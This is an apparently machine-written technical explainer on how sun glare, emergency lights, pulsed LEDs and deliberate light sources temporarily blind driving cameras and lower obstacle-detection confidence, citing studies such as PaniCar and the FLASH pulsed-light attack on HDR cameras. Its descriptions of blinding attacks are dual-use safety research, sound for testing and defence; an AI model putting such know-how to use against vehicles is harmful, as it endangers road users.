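# Testing camera-based obstacle detection against temporary blinding by bright or flashing light

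## How does a bright or flashing light blind a driving camera?

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen, and software searches its images for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other obstacles. A driver assistance system can use the results to warn the driver or brake in an emergency, while an automated vehicle uses them to steer and brake. In both cases, the software needs enough detail in the image to find the obstacle. A low sun, an oncoming headlight or a flashing beacon can remove that detail for a fraction of a second or much longer.

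Transient lighting interference is light that disturbs a camera's image for a limited time, as a single event or as repeated flashes. Temporary blinding occurs when this light hides image content that the detector needs, and it ends when the light disappears or the camera adapts. During blinding, the image may be white, too dark, or mostly usable except for a streak of light that covers a cyclist the detector needs to find.

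### From the lens to the brakes

Light from the road passes through the windscreen and the lens to the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive pixels. The sensor turns the light into numbers, and an image signal processor turns the numbers into a colour picture, reducing noise and adjusting contrast. Software then processes the picture. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on vehicle cameras, also describes a feedback loop called exposure control, in which the software measures the picture's brightness and sends the sensor new settings for the next picture.

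The first software to deal with obstacles is the object detector, usually a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. It draws a box around each object and names its class. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next to work out each object's path and speed. To avoid hitting a moving object, the vehicle needs to know where it is heading as well as where it is (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*). Planning software uses the predicted paths to choose a manoeuvre, and the control system carries it out using the brakes, throttle and steering.

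Bright light degrades the image in the first half of this chain, and the effects appear in the second half. Later steps can estimate the lost detail from earlier frames or other sensors, but they cannot recover it from the affected frame because the sensor did not record it.

### Stray light in the windscreen and the lens

An ideal lens would send all the light from one point in the scene to one point on the sensor, but real lenses scatter some of it. *Comprehensive stray light (flare) testing* (Knappen, 2023) defines stray light as any light that reaches the sensor other than by the designed optical path. It can cause phantom objects, false colours and loss of contrast. The vocabulary varies widely between authors, and *Image Flare measurement according to ISO 18844* (Wueller, 2016) describes it as "currently a mess". Two terms are enough to separate the effects that matter on the road.

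Veiling glare is scattered light that spreads over the image and lowers its contrast, like sunlight on a dirty windscreen. Dark areas lose the most contrast because the added light is large relative to their original brightness. A pedestrian in dark clothes may differ only slightly in brightness from a dark road, and the glare makes the relative difference even smaller. Lens flare appears as streaks, spots or halos when light from a bright source reflects back and forth between the glass surfaces of the lens. It covers part of the image and can hide whatever is behind it. In sample images in *FlareX* (2025), a dataset for flare-removal software, an object detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind the flare and mistook some bicycles for motorcycles.

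A light source can interfere with a camera even when it is outside the picture. Wueller shows two photographs of the same riders, taken at about the same time, in which a slight turn of the camera relative to a light outside the field of view changed the contrast dramatically. A bend in the road can therefore start or end the interference by turning a car's camera relative to the sun. According to Ansys' *External Stray Light Analysis for Automotive Windshields*, a guide to the company's optical simulation software, light from the sun, street lamps and headlights can also reflect within the windscreen's laminated glass and reach the camera as ghost images or veiling glare.

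Lens coatings reduce stray light but don't eliminate it. No exposure setting removes it either, because it reaches the same pixels at the same time as the light that forms the image.

### Saturation and slow exposure control

During an exposure, each pixel collects light and stores it as electric charge. A pixel saturates when it has collected all the light it can record. Any brighter light gives the same reading, so a headlamp and the pale van behind it can merge into one white patch.

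How soon this happens depends on the exposure time, the gain (the amplification of the signal) and the sensor's dynamic range, which is the ratio, in decibels, between the brightest and darkest detail it can record together. The scene at a tunnel exit can span 120 dB, about a million to one, while an ordinary image with 8 bits per pixel covers 48 dB in theory, or about 250 to one. A single exposure of that kind must therefore lose detail at either the bright end of the scene or the dark end, and the exposure control determines which.

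Ordinary exposure control keeps the average brightness of the picture near a target. It can only react to pictures already taken, so it lags when the light changes abruptly. Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026), in *Bracketing Shows the Way*, measured this delay by driving a one-fifth-scale car out of a tunnel, from about 30 lux into daylight of about 80,000 lux. With ordinary exposure control, almost every pixel saturated at the exit, and for about one second the software found almost nothing it could match between images.

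The one-second figure may not apply directly to obstacle detection on a road car. The experiment tested software that estimates the vehicle's own position, and the camera took only four images a second. The researchers chose this low rate so that the small car would travel as far between images as a road vehicle moving at 32 metres per second with a 30-frame-per-second camera. The delay probably carries over to a road car better as a number of frames than as a time. It lasted about four frames, so if the control needs a similar number at 30 frames a second, the blindness would last closer to an eighth of a second.

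Entering the tunnel caused no comparable trouble because the light changed more gradually there. *JOCA* (2025), a study of designing a camera together with its control software, found a similar asymmetry in simulated jumps between night and day. A control that relied on the previous frame's brightness often produced saturated images when the scene went from dark to bright, but when it went from bright to dark, detection was about as good as in constant darkness.

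Exposure control can also overexpose the part of the picture that matters, even when it works as intended, because it adjusts to the picture's average brightness. *Zeus* (2020) describes a university team's self-driving car that recognised a green traffic light before it entered a ten-metre tunnel. Inside, the exposure control adapted to the dim walls, which overexposed the scene beyond the exit. The traffic light detector made an error, and the car slowed down for no reason.

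A lamp at night can produce the opposite error. If the lamp and its glare fill much of the frame, the average brightness rises, the control shortens the exposure, and unlit objects appear black. If the lamp fills only a small area, the average hardly changes and the region around the lamp stays saturated. After the lamp disappears, a shortened exposure can persist for several frames, so detection may recover later than the lighting does. Recovery time is the interval from the end of the disturbance until detection is back at its required level.

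### Light that changes within a frame

Saturation and glare can occur even with a steady lamp. Other faults occur only when the light changes while the camera is recording, and they depend on timing as much as on brightness.

Most driving cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the sensor's rows one after another, from the top of the picture to the bottom. Under a pulsing lamp, some rows collect light while the lamp is on and others while it is off, so the picture shows bright and dark bands. The appendix to *VDFP* (2026), which deals with phone recordings of screens, states that shorter exposures generally make the bands worse. A single very brief flash can likewise whiten only a strip of the picture.

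LED lamps pulse by design because their electronics dim them by switching them on and off very quickly. The duty cycle, the share of each cycle during which the lamp is on, sets the brightness. People see a steady light, but the same lamp may blink in the camera's images. Deegan (2018), in *LED flicker*, defines the effect as this mismatch. Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021), in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, note that lamp designers are nearly free to choose the pulse rate once it exceeds 90 per second, the rate needed to keep people from noticing.

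In one of their simulated cases, a lamp pulses 70 times a second with a duty cycle of 10%, so it is on for about 1.4 milliseconds and off for almost 13. If the timing is random, more than half of all 5-millisecond exposures fall entirely within the dark gap and miss the lamp's light. Daylight makes this more likely because cameras use short exposures in bright scenes. Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, gives the example of an LED traffic light that a camera records as off. An exposure of about 11 milliseconds always catches some light from a lamp that pulses faster than 90 times a second, because it covers a whole cycle.

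A small difference in pulse rate can determine whether a lamp looks steady or flashing on camera. Wittpahl and colleagues compare two lamps filmed at 30 frames a second. A lamp at 180.0 pulses a second completes exactly six cycles between frames, so every frame catches it at the same point in its cycle and it looks steady. At 180.5 pulses a second, each frame catches the lamp slightly later in its cycle, so it seems to brighten and fade once every two seconds. A headlamp that appears to do this can be mistaken for a turn signal.

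Flicker of this kind mostly hides the lamp, while the vehicle carrying it may remain fully visible. It also changes how the obstacle appears when the pulsing lamp lights the scene. Image Engineering's *Flicker Detection*, a guide from a German camera test laboratory, distinguishes lamps within the camera's view from lamps outside it that illuminate the scene, as in a parking garage. There, a pedestrian and the walls can both brighten and darken from frame to frame.

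### When HDR exposures disagree

High dynamic range (HDR) imaging, the car industry's main way of dealing with saturation, keeps detail in both very bright and very dark areas. Kühr and colleagues describe some sensors that put several different kinds of light-sensitive elements in each pixel, and others that take several pictures of the scene with different settings and merge them. Earlier automotive sensors read three or four exposures in succession, according to AutoSens, which runs conferences on vehicle sensing.

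To merge successive exposures, the processor takes the dark parts of the scene from the long exposure and the bright parts from the short one, then scales and combines them. This method assumes that nothing important changed between the exposures. If something moved, the merged picture can show ghosts, which are doubled or smeared outlines. If the light changed, the exposures record different brightnesses for the same patch of road. For example, if a flash occurs during the long exposure but not the short one, the road appears bright in the long exposure and dark in the short one, and the merging software cannot produce a picture that matches both.

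Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, studied this contradiction on eight kinds of camera, from phones to a driver assistance device. Depending on the camera, the merged picture came out dark, overexposed or low in contrast. The dark result is surprising because someone checking for a blinded camera would expect a white image. It also makes a test with steady light a poor guide to how the same camera behaves under flashing light. Ordinary LED lamps can also disrupt the merging, without any attacker.

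Sensors that record the whole range at once avoid this fault. In a simulated night scene in *ISETHDR* (2024), each pixel had a large and a small light-collecting element. Flare saturated large areas of the image from the large elements, but the image from the small elements kept enough contrast in some of those areas to make a motorcyclist more visible. The flare was still present because it arose in the lens. Pixels that can hold more charge allow longer exposures, which suppress LED flicker without losing the bright areas, but they also blur moving objects, according to AutoSens. Each of these designs avoids one weakness but has another, so a tester needs to know which design a camera has before choosing the test light.

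### How a poor image becomes a missed obstacle

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores any object that scores below a chosen detection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a parked car normally scores 0.9. If flare changes the car's colours and edges so much that they no longer resemble the network's training images, the score might drop to 0.4. The detector has still found something in the right place, but the system discards the detection and acts as if the car were not there.

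In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) observed detection scores that rose and fell with the flashes of emergency lights and at times dipped below any reasonable threshold. Lowering the threshold would keep more of these weak detections but also let in more false ones, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow or a reflection is also dangerous. The choice of threshold therefore reflects a judgement about which error is worse, and a detection rate means little without the threshold used.

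A miss in one frame is usually harmless. At 30 frames a second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels less than a metre. Many trackers also keep an object for a set number of frames without a new detection and predict its position in the meantime. A detection dropout is a run of consecutive frames in which the detector misses an obstacle, and it can last longer than the tracker keeps the object.

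A miss rate averaged over frames does not show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector misses every tenth frame in one ten-second recording of 300 frames, and misses 30 frames in a row but no others in a second recording of the same length. Both recordings have a miss rate of 10%. The scattered misses would probably leave braking unaffected, but in the second recording the detector loses the obstacle for a full second, during which the car travels 28 metres.

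The effect of a dropout also depends on when the obstacle comes into range. If the tracker is already following the obstacle when the light strikes, it can extrapolate from the obstacle's position and speed. It has no such history for an obstacle that first comes into range during the dropout, and because many trackers need several detections to start a track, the delay continues after the image has recovered. Even an established track may not bridge the dropout. Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to one of their detectors, on a recording of a car with flashing emergency lights, and none of them made up for the lost detections.

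### Light sources by time course

Light sources that look very different can cause the same problem for a camera, so it is useful to sort them by how the light reaching the lens changes over time.

| Time course at the lens | Examples | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Steady but passing | Low sun, oncoming headlights | Veiling glare, flare, saturation |
| Periodic, slow | Emergency lights | Glare and saturation that come and go over many frames |
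| Periodic, fast | Pulsed LED lamps | Lamps missing from frames, bands, HDR exposures that disagree |
| Single | Camera flash, brief reflection of the sun | A few spoiled frames, then recovery |
| Deliberate | Laser, strobe | Any of the above |

A steady light that passes out of view blinds the camera for a time that depends on the positions of the light and the camera. Oncoming headlights are gone once the other car has passed, but a low sun can stay in front of the camera for as long as the road keeps the same direction. A tunnel exit is similar, except that the bright light remains and the blinding ends when the camera adapts.

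The two periodic classes should be treated separately because one is much slower than the frame rate and the other is faster. The emergency light that Feldman and colleagues measured flashed at about 1.3 cycles a second, so at 30 frames a second one cycle lasted about 23 frames. Exposure control may begin to adapt to each flash and then have to undo the change. A pulsed LED goes through three or more cycles in a single frame, which is too fast for exposure control to follow, so the effect on the image depends on which part of the cycle the exposure catches.

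A steady lamp can cause periodic flare when the car is moving. Night-time recordings in *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) contain regular bursts of flare as the car passes under one street lamp after another, even though the lamps themselves do not change. A description of the lamp alone would therefore miss this disturbance. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole frames, but the geometry is the same for an ordinary camera.

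Deliberate light is classed by intent, and its timing can resemble that of any other class. Kühr and colleagues describe camera blinding as an attack that saturates the sensor with a strong beam and whose effect does not persist. An attacker can create conditions that rarely occur in ordinary traffic, such as a bright source that stays on the lens. The optics and sensor respond to deliberate and accidental light by the same mechanisms, so attack studies are also useful for testing against accidental blinding.

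### Damage, darkness, fog and dirt

Temporary blinding does not damage the camera, but a powerful laser can destroy pixels and leave a defect in every later picture, whatever the light. A tester can tell temporary blinding from permanent damage by photographing the same scene before the exposure and again after the camera has had time to adapt. If the second picture shows dead spots or lines that the first did not, the exposure has damaged the camera, and later runs with it cannot be used to test temporary blinding.

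In darkness, the camera lengthens the exposure and raises the gain, which makes the picture blurred and noisy, but nothing saturates. Darkness and blinding often occur together, because a lamp that would be harmless at noon can dominate the picture at night. If a detector fails beside a flashing light on an unlit road, the cause may be too little light on the obstacle, so the relevant comparison is the same scene with the lamp off.

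Fog and veiling glare both lower contrast by scattering light, but fog scatters it in the air between the obstacle and the camera. Distant objects lose more contrast than near ones, and changing the exposure or turning the camera doesn't clear the fog. Dirt on the lens or windscreen blocks or blurs part of the view until someone cleans it off. Zhang and colleagues, using a scale from 0 to 5, gave ordinary cameras the worst score for both strong light and contamination.

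Dirt and bright light also worsen each other's effects. Wueller warns that a single fingerprint on the front of a lens can raise the measured flare tenfold. A camera that copes with a low sun when tested behind clean glass may fail under the same sun after a week of winter driving has dirtied the glass.

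## How badly do bright and flashing lights affect obstacle detection?

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Tesla cars with the Autopilot driver assistance system switched on crashed into vehicles at 16 emergency or roadwork scenes, all on controlled-access highways in the United States. The vehicles they hit included police cars, fire engines and trucks that shield road crews. Vehicles at such scenes usually flash their lights, so researchers suspected that the lights had disrupted the Teslas' cameras.

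The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated the crashes but did not settle that question. According to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), collision warnings activated just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. Many of the cars therefore detected an obstacle, but too late. Flashing lights could have delayed detection, but so could software that handles stationary vehicles poorly in any light. Feldman and colleagues, who began their PaniCar study because of these crashes, also ask why the cars' radar did not detect the parked vehicles. Light doesn't blind radar, so a blinded camera cannot fully explain a crash by a car that had both sensors.

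These crashes also can't be used to tell whether flashing lights make a crash more likely, because the group includes no unlit vehicles for comparison. NHTSA removed one crash because the Tesla had hit a vehicle that was stopped out of traffic with no lights on, which made sense for an inquiry into emergency scenes.

By 2024 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes with alleged Autopilot use, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) put most weight on inattentive drivers. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency also mentioned the limits of Autopilot's obstacle detection, but it did not name light as a cause. (It has a separate inquiry into Tesla crashes in sun glare and other poor visibility.)

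In a letter to developers of driverless cars on July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with first responders. It said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the agency identified no specific incidents or companies.

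A car that fails to respond to a flashing light may have recorded the light clearly but not recognized that it meant the road was closed. The cones on NHTSA's list point towards this explanation, since cones give off no light that could blind a camera. To isolate the effect of the light itself, testers have to compare the same scene with and without it.

### Confidence scores under emergency lights

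Feldman and colleagues bought emergency lights online, mounted them on ordinary cars, and filmed the cars with the cameras of seven commercial driver assistance systems. Two of the systems, in a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", can steer and control speed at the same time while the driver supervises. The other five are simpler camera units from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing, which mainly give warnings.

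The researchers then ran the videos through four widely used open detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), all trained on the same public collection of labelled pictures. The commercial products supplied only the video, so the experiment did not test whether their own software would have missed the car.

In the first recording, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with its emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off but fluctuated once the lights came on, sometimes dropping below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of frames from the Tesla camera, SSD gave the car a confidence score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Hardly any system could use a detection threshold low enough to keep the 0.03 detection.

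The researchers repeated the recording with all seven systems and a phone, using a different set of lights, and SSD's scores again dropped below 0.4. Even before the lights came on, some cameras gave steadier scores than others. A tester therefore needs a lights-off recording from each camera, because fluctuations that seem to be caused by the light may have been present before it came on.

The timing of the dips gives the best evidence that the lights caused them. Feldman and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its repeating rhythms, to the confidence scores from a one-minute recording. For all four detectors, a peak appeared at about 1.3 cycles a second when the lights were on and disappeared when they were off. The team then pointed a photodiode, a sensor that measures light without forming an image, at the same type of lamp in a laboratory and found a peak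 at the same rate, a match that a passing cloud or an unstable detector would not produce.

The matching rhythm doesn't show which step in the camera or the software went wrong. The researchers suggest that flare changed the car's colours so much that the detectors no longer recognised it. However, they compared colours in only two frames, so the comparison is more of an illustration than a test.

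### Two sets of lights, two different results

The average effect was much milder than the effect in the worst frames. Feldman and colleagues filmed 14 flash patterns with the AZDOME camera, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red-and-blue set. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames. With the red-and-blue set, 20% of its confidence scores were below 0.4.

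Colour probably does not explain the difference. In a separate test, blue, yellow and red lights all made Faster R-CNN's confidence fluctuate more, and the researchers concluded that colour had no effect. Brightness, lamp layout or flash pattern could still explain the difference. The paper gives the lights' shop listings but not their luminous intensity, so another laboratory could buy the same lights without knowing how they compare with those on a real police car.

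The share of low scores also doesn't show how long each gap lasted. If the red-and-blue lights flashed 1.3 times a second, like the blue set, and all the low scores in a cycle were consecutive, each gap would last about 0.15 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about four metres in that time. A gap that short would rarely matter for an obstacle the system was already tracking.

Three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, did not make up for the lost detections. The researchers ran them on Faster R-CNN's results from a recording of the blue lights, the combination that had lost few detections in the 14-pattern test. They judged the trackers by their confidence scores, which dipped much as they had without tracking. Planning software depends on whether the tracker keeps predicting the car's position through the dip, which a confidence score doesn't measure. The result is a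 good reason not to assume that tracking will solve the problem, but it is too narrow to show that tracking cannot help.

### Darkness, camera settings and distance

For most of the other tests, Feldman and colleagues used a phone instead of a driver assistance camera. They placed it in front of a car with emergency lights on its roof, usually five metres away, and changed one condition at a time. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN.

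| Condition | Range tested | Result with the lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient light | 0 to 160,000 lux | Lowest score 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in the brightest light |
| Exposure time | 1/500 to 1/30 of a second | Longer exposures gave wider swings in confidence |
| ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting) | 300 to 3,200 | Higher settings gave narrower swings |
| Frame rate | 24 to 120 frames a second | No change |
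| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Best average at 10 metres; some missed detections at 3 and 30 metres |
| Viewing direction | Five angles | Swings at every angle, with the best scores from one diagonal view |

All four detectors were clearly less stable in the dark, but the lowest score there was 0.59, which a system with a detection threshold of 0.5 would still accept. The lights in this test therefore weakened detection but did not prevent it. The much deeper dips in the Tesla recording involved a different camera, car and set of lights, and the experiments don't show which of these caused the deeper dips.

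The results for exposure time and ISO are harder to explain. Increasing one made the scores less stable and increasing the other made them more stable, although both changes brighten the picture. The paper gives no reason for the difference. It would be unwise to choose camera settings based on these two results until someone repeats the test with a driving camera.

A camera with a higher frame rate takes more pictures during each flash, but the flash lasts just as long, so the detector still receives the same range of good and bad images. A requirement that limits the number of missed frames would therefore be harder for a fast camera to meet than a slow one, even if both lost the obstacle for the same time.

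At three metres, the car filled 74% of the picture and the lights saturated much of it. At 30 metres, the car filled only 0.9%, and the glare could hide it completely. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs roughly 50 metres to stop, even with hard braking, so the tests did not reach the distance at which a highway driving system would have to decide whether to brake.

### From parked cars to real traffic

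In the staged recordings, nothing moved except the light. On a real approach, the obstacle grows in the picture and the flare shifts as the angle to the lamp changes. This could help detection by giving the detector a clear view between flashes, or hinder it by moving the flare across the obstacle when it needs to be detected. Stationary recordings can't show which effect is stronger.

The researchers also measured only whether the detector found the car carrying the lights. A police officer standing beside that car is smaller, is often darker and has no lamp attached. The paper's warning that detectors could miss objects near emergency vehicles is plausible, but the experiments do not include a person beside the car.

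The researchers also tested the detectors on YouTube footage of real emergency vehicles, which they collected mainly to evaluate a remedy. Without modification, Faster R-CNN gave scores above 0.5 in 71% of cases, YOLO in 51% and SSD in 47%. These figures suggest that the problem is not limited to lights bought online. However, the footage has no matching scenes with the lights off, and its resolution and viewing angle vary, so some of the low scores may have other causes.

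Emergency lights can also make a vehicle easier to detect if the software is trained to detect them. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) tested such software. In stationary tests at night, it detected the light almost every time at distances up to 40 or 50 metres. By day, it was this reliable only up to 20 or 30 metres, because the light stood out less. When vehicles drove past, it detected the light in more than 99% of cases at night and more than 91% by day.

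These results don't contradict PaniCar, because the two studies tested detection of different things. Darkness makes the lamp stand out but hides the body of the vehicle, so a detector trained on lamps improves at night while one trained on cars gets worse. From the lamp alone, the driving system can determine that something is there, but not how far the vehicle extends into the lane or whether someone is standing next to it.

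### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Researchers have deliberately blinded driving cameras since at least 2015, when Petit and colleagues aimed lasers and LEDs at a commercial driver assistance camera. Such experiments showed that enough light can wash out a picture, but they revealed less about flashing light, which may affect a camera through its brightness, its timing or both. PaniCar compared lights on with lights off, so it cannot separate these causes either.

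Domeke and colleagues' attack, FLASH, uses pulsed light to make an HDR camera's successive exposures inconsistent with one another. They tested eight camera platforms, seven of them indoors in front of a target board. Each of the seven recorded the same scene with no added light, with a steady light, with a light that flashed at a random rate, and with the FLASH pulses. The steady light delivered the same illuminance to the camera as the FLASH source.

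If detection fails on a picture under the steady light as well, brightness is enough to explain the failure. If it fails under random flashing, almost any flashing light might cause the failure. Only a failure that occurs under the FLASH pulses and neither of the other lights suggests that the timing of the pulses is the cause.

A Wyze home security camera gave the clearest result of this kind. The scene was dim, with a median brightness of 11.2 in the recorded picture. The steady light raised this to 68.2 and the random flashing raised it to 81.5, but the FLASH pulses lowered it to 9.0, darker than with no lamp at all. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials, as if the scene had gone dark, and in none of the 20 trials with the other two lights.

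The other cameras reacted in different ways. The table shows how many frames lost at least half their brightness under the FLASH pulses, compared with the steady light and the random flashing.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% | Some frames collapse into darkness |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
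| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | 27.0% | 30.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% | Brighter than under steady light, but some frames darker than under random flashing |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Picture brightens |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light, slightly darker than under random flashing |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Contrast falls in parts of the picture |

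The percentages compare each frame with the steady-light recording, which was itself brighter than normal. A frame can therefore lose more than half its brightness by this measure and still look much like the original dim scene, as happened with the Wyze camera. The percentages show that the camera handled the pulses abnormally, but not that a third or half of the frames turned black in a scene that had been clearly visible.

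The iPhone result shows how an average can hide a failure. Half of its frames were at least 80% darker than under the steady light, yet the median change in brightness was an increase of 214%. The phone was switching between very bright and very dark frames. Someone who checked only the median would have concluded the picture was too bright and missed the dark frames.

The Raspberry Pi HQ camera was not using HDR, yet more than a quarter of its frames darkened by at least half. Only 1.0% of its frames darkened by at least 80% compared with steady light, and 6.3% compared with random flashing. Disagreement between HDR exposures therefore seems to cause the most severe failures on some cameras, while ordinary exposure control or other processing can cause weaker ones.

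Surrounding light reduced the effect considerably. In a simulated room, the pictures degraded severely under the worst night-time conditions but changed by less than about 8% in daytime lighting. The iPhone's reaction also shrank to about a tenth of its size when the researchers added a modest amount of room light.

### The OpenPilot trial

The eighth platform was a comma 3X, a driver assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues tested it outdoors in a parked car, with a traffic cone, a speed-limit sign or a pedestrian in view. In 23 of the 100 frames they compared, the area around the cone lost at least half its brightness. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. In most frames, however, the area around the cone became brighter, and the median increase was 234%.

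The pedestrian and the sign never darkened to this extent. In the median frame, the area around the pedestrian was about four times as bright as before, and the contrast with the background increased. The researchers observed glare near the lamp and a dark horizontal band that hid part of the road. They also saw glare and flare around the sign. The sign and the cone were affected quite differently in the same recording, so a test with a single target could easily have missed the worst effect or exaggerated it.

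The car trial also lacked the controls that made the indoor experiments convincing. It compared the pulsing lamp only with the lamp switched off, not with a steady light or random flashing. The pulsing lamp degraded the driving camera's picture, but a steady lamp of the same brightness might have had some of the same effect.

OpenPilot's display also changed. It showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the pulses it showed neither. The software might have lost the object, rejected the camera image or stopped planning for some other reason. The researchers did not record its internal state, and they do not claim that object detection failed. PaniCar measured detector scores but left the camera's processing largely unexamined, while FLASH examined the picture but did not measure detection.

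### Steady glare from the sun and headlights

Sunlight can last longer than any emergency light stays in view, though it doesn't flash. The most useful recent figures come from *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026). Mehra, Riffard and colleagues used pairs of driving pictures, one taken in visible light and the other in short-wave infrared (SWIR), which is invisible to people and less affected by glare. They ran a detector trained for each kind of picture and compared its results with hand-drawn labels.

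In scenes with glare on the windscreen, the visible-light detector found 33% of the labelled objects and the infrared detector found 72%. The same visible-light detector found 76% on the researchers' general test pictures, which cover sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. Glare made it miss vehicles but caused few false detections, as 87% of its detections were correct in glare, compared with 88% in the general test.

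A driving camera can miss two thirds of obstacles in severe glare, but these figures can't be used to estimate how often that happens or the miss rate in sun glare generally. Mehra and colleagues picked the glare scenes because the infrared camera had done better in them, so scenes that the ordinary camera handled well were left out. Their labels also include objects that a person could see only in the infrared picture. Most of the labelled objects were cars, so the figures are weak evidence about how well the camera detects pedestrians or cyclists.

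A recording of a drive through a tunnel avoids some of this selection. The researchers counted how often the detectors found two vehicles ahead in about 200 frames. At the entrance, the visible-light camera briefly did better than the infrared one. Near the far end, glare saturated the visible-light image and detections from it dropped sharply, while the infrared results stayed fairly stable. Outside, in normal light, the two cameras performed about equally well. The drop began before the car left the tunnel, so a test that starts at the exit would miss part of it.

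The effect of glare also depends on where it falls in the picture. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) edited glare into 688 recorded driving scenes and gave them to a model that plans the car's path directly from camera images. With the original pictures, the planned path came within two metres of the hazard in 10.9% of scenes. Medium-strength glare over the hazard raised this to 14.5%, and strong glare there raised it to 18.5%. Medium-strength glare elsewhere in the picture gave 10.6%, almost the same as the original pictures. Repeating the test on the original pictures gave 11.0%, so the increases are much larger than the variation between runs.

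In the same study, strong glare that appeared suddenly did less harm (14.4%) than strong glare that was present throughout. The model may have benefited from the clear frames just before the glare began, which fits the idea that a system copes better with an obstacle it has already seen. However, edited pictures don't reproduce the camera's own reaction to a sudden light.

Other evidence on steady light is less precise. Zhang and colleagues show pictures from a test in which a lamp produced 200,000 lux, about twice the illuminance of direct sunlight, and reduced the camera's visibility almost to zero. In computer simulations, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that the height of the sun significantly affected how well the system recognised its surroundings. Its example of severe sun glare also involved an altered stop sign, so it does not show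 how much of the failure the glare caused.

The evidence is weakest for headlights. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a conference paper about new tests from Europe's car safety rating programme, lists both headlight glare and sun glare as challenges for vehicle sensors, but the experiments that measured detection rates used the sun or emergency lights. Results from flashing roof lights are a poor guide to the effect of headlights, because an oncoming headlamp sits lower, aims a steady beam along the road and often has a second lamp beside it.

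### Where the results agree

PaniCar and FLASH both found that the same flashing lamp did much less harm in brighter conditions than in dark ones. Sun glare, however, can hide a vehicle in the middle of the day, even though the sun also lights the scene. Testing only at night would therefore cover emergency lights fairly well but miss sun glare.

The failures were also intermittent across these studies. In PaniCar, confidence dipped with the flashes. The iPhone switched between bright and dark frames, and the cone darkened in about a quarter of the frames while most of the others became brighter. The edited scenes and the OpenPilot trial also show that the result depends on where the light falls relative to the obstacle. PaniCar placed its lamps on the obstacle, which is realistic for a police car but probably close to the worst position for the detector.

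The effect varies too much to summarize in a single figure. With the same detector, one set of emergency lights caused hardly any loss, while another pushed a fifth of the scores below 0.4. The same pulses darkened one camera's picture and brightened another's. Some of this variation comes from the cameras and detectors, but some may come from differences in lamp brightness and timing that the researchers did not measure.

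## How are the intensity and duration of a light disturbance described for a test?

Testers have to state how much light reached the camera and how it changed over time, in numbers with units, so that others can repeat the test or compare it with conditions on a real road. If they report only "a bright, brief flash", two laboratories can test the same camera and get opposite results without being able to tell why. One may have used a lamp ten times as strong, placed it closer or left it on for longer.

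### Candela at the lamp, lux at the lens

Luminous intensity, in candela, is the visible light a lamp sends in a given direction, and it does not depend on how far away the camera is. Illuminance, in lux, is the visible light arriving on each square metre of a surface, and it drops quickly with distance from the lamp. The CIE International Lighting Vocabulary entry *illuminance* defines the quantity at a single point, so a reading applies only where the meter is placed, which in a camera test is at the lens.

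For a small lamp, a simple formula links the two quantities:

E = I × cos(θ) / d²

Here E is the illuminance at the lens in lux, I is the luminous intensity towards the camera in candela, d is the distance in metres, and θ is the angle between the direction to the lamp and the optical axis, the direction in which the lens points. A 1,000-candela lamp straight ahead gives 1,000 / 10² = 10 lux at 10 metres and 1,000 / 50² = 0.4 lux at 50 metres. A car that drives from 50 metres to 10 metres away therefore receives 25 times as much light from the same lamp. At 30 degrees off the axis, the lamp gives 8.7 lux at 10 metres.

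The formula treats the lamp as a point, which is inaccurate at close range. Ryer (1997), in *Basic Principles*, gives the rule of thumb that the distance should be more than five times the largest dimension of the source, which keeps the error to about 1%. A light bar 1.2 metres wide must therefore be more than six metres away. In a test at three metres, it is safer to measure the value directly with a meter placed where the lens will be.

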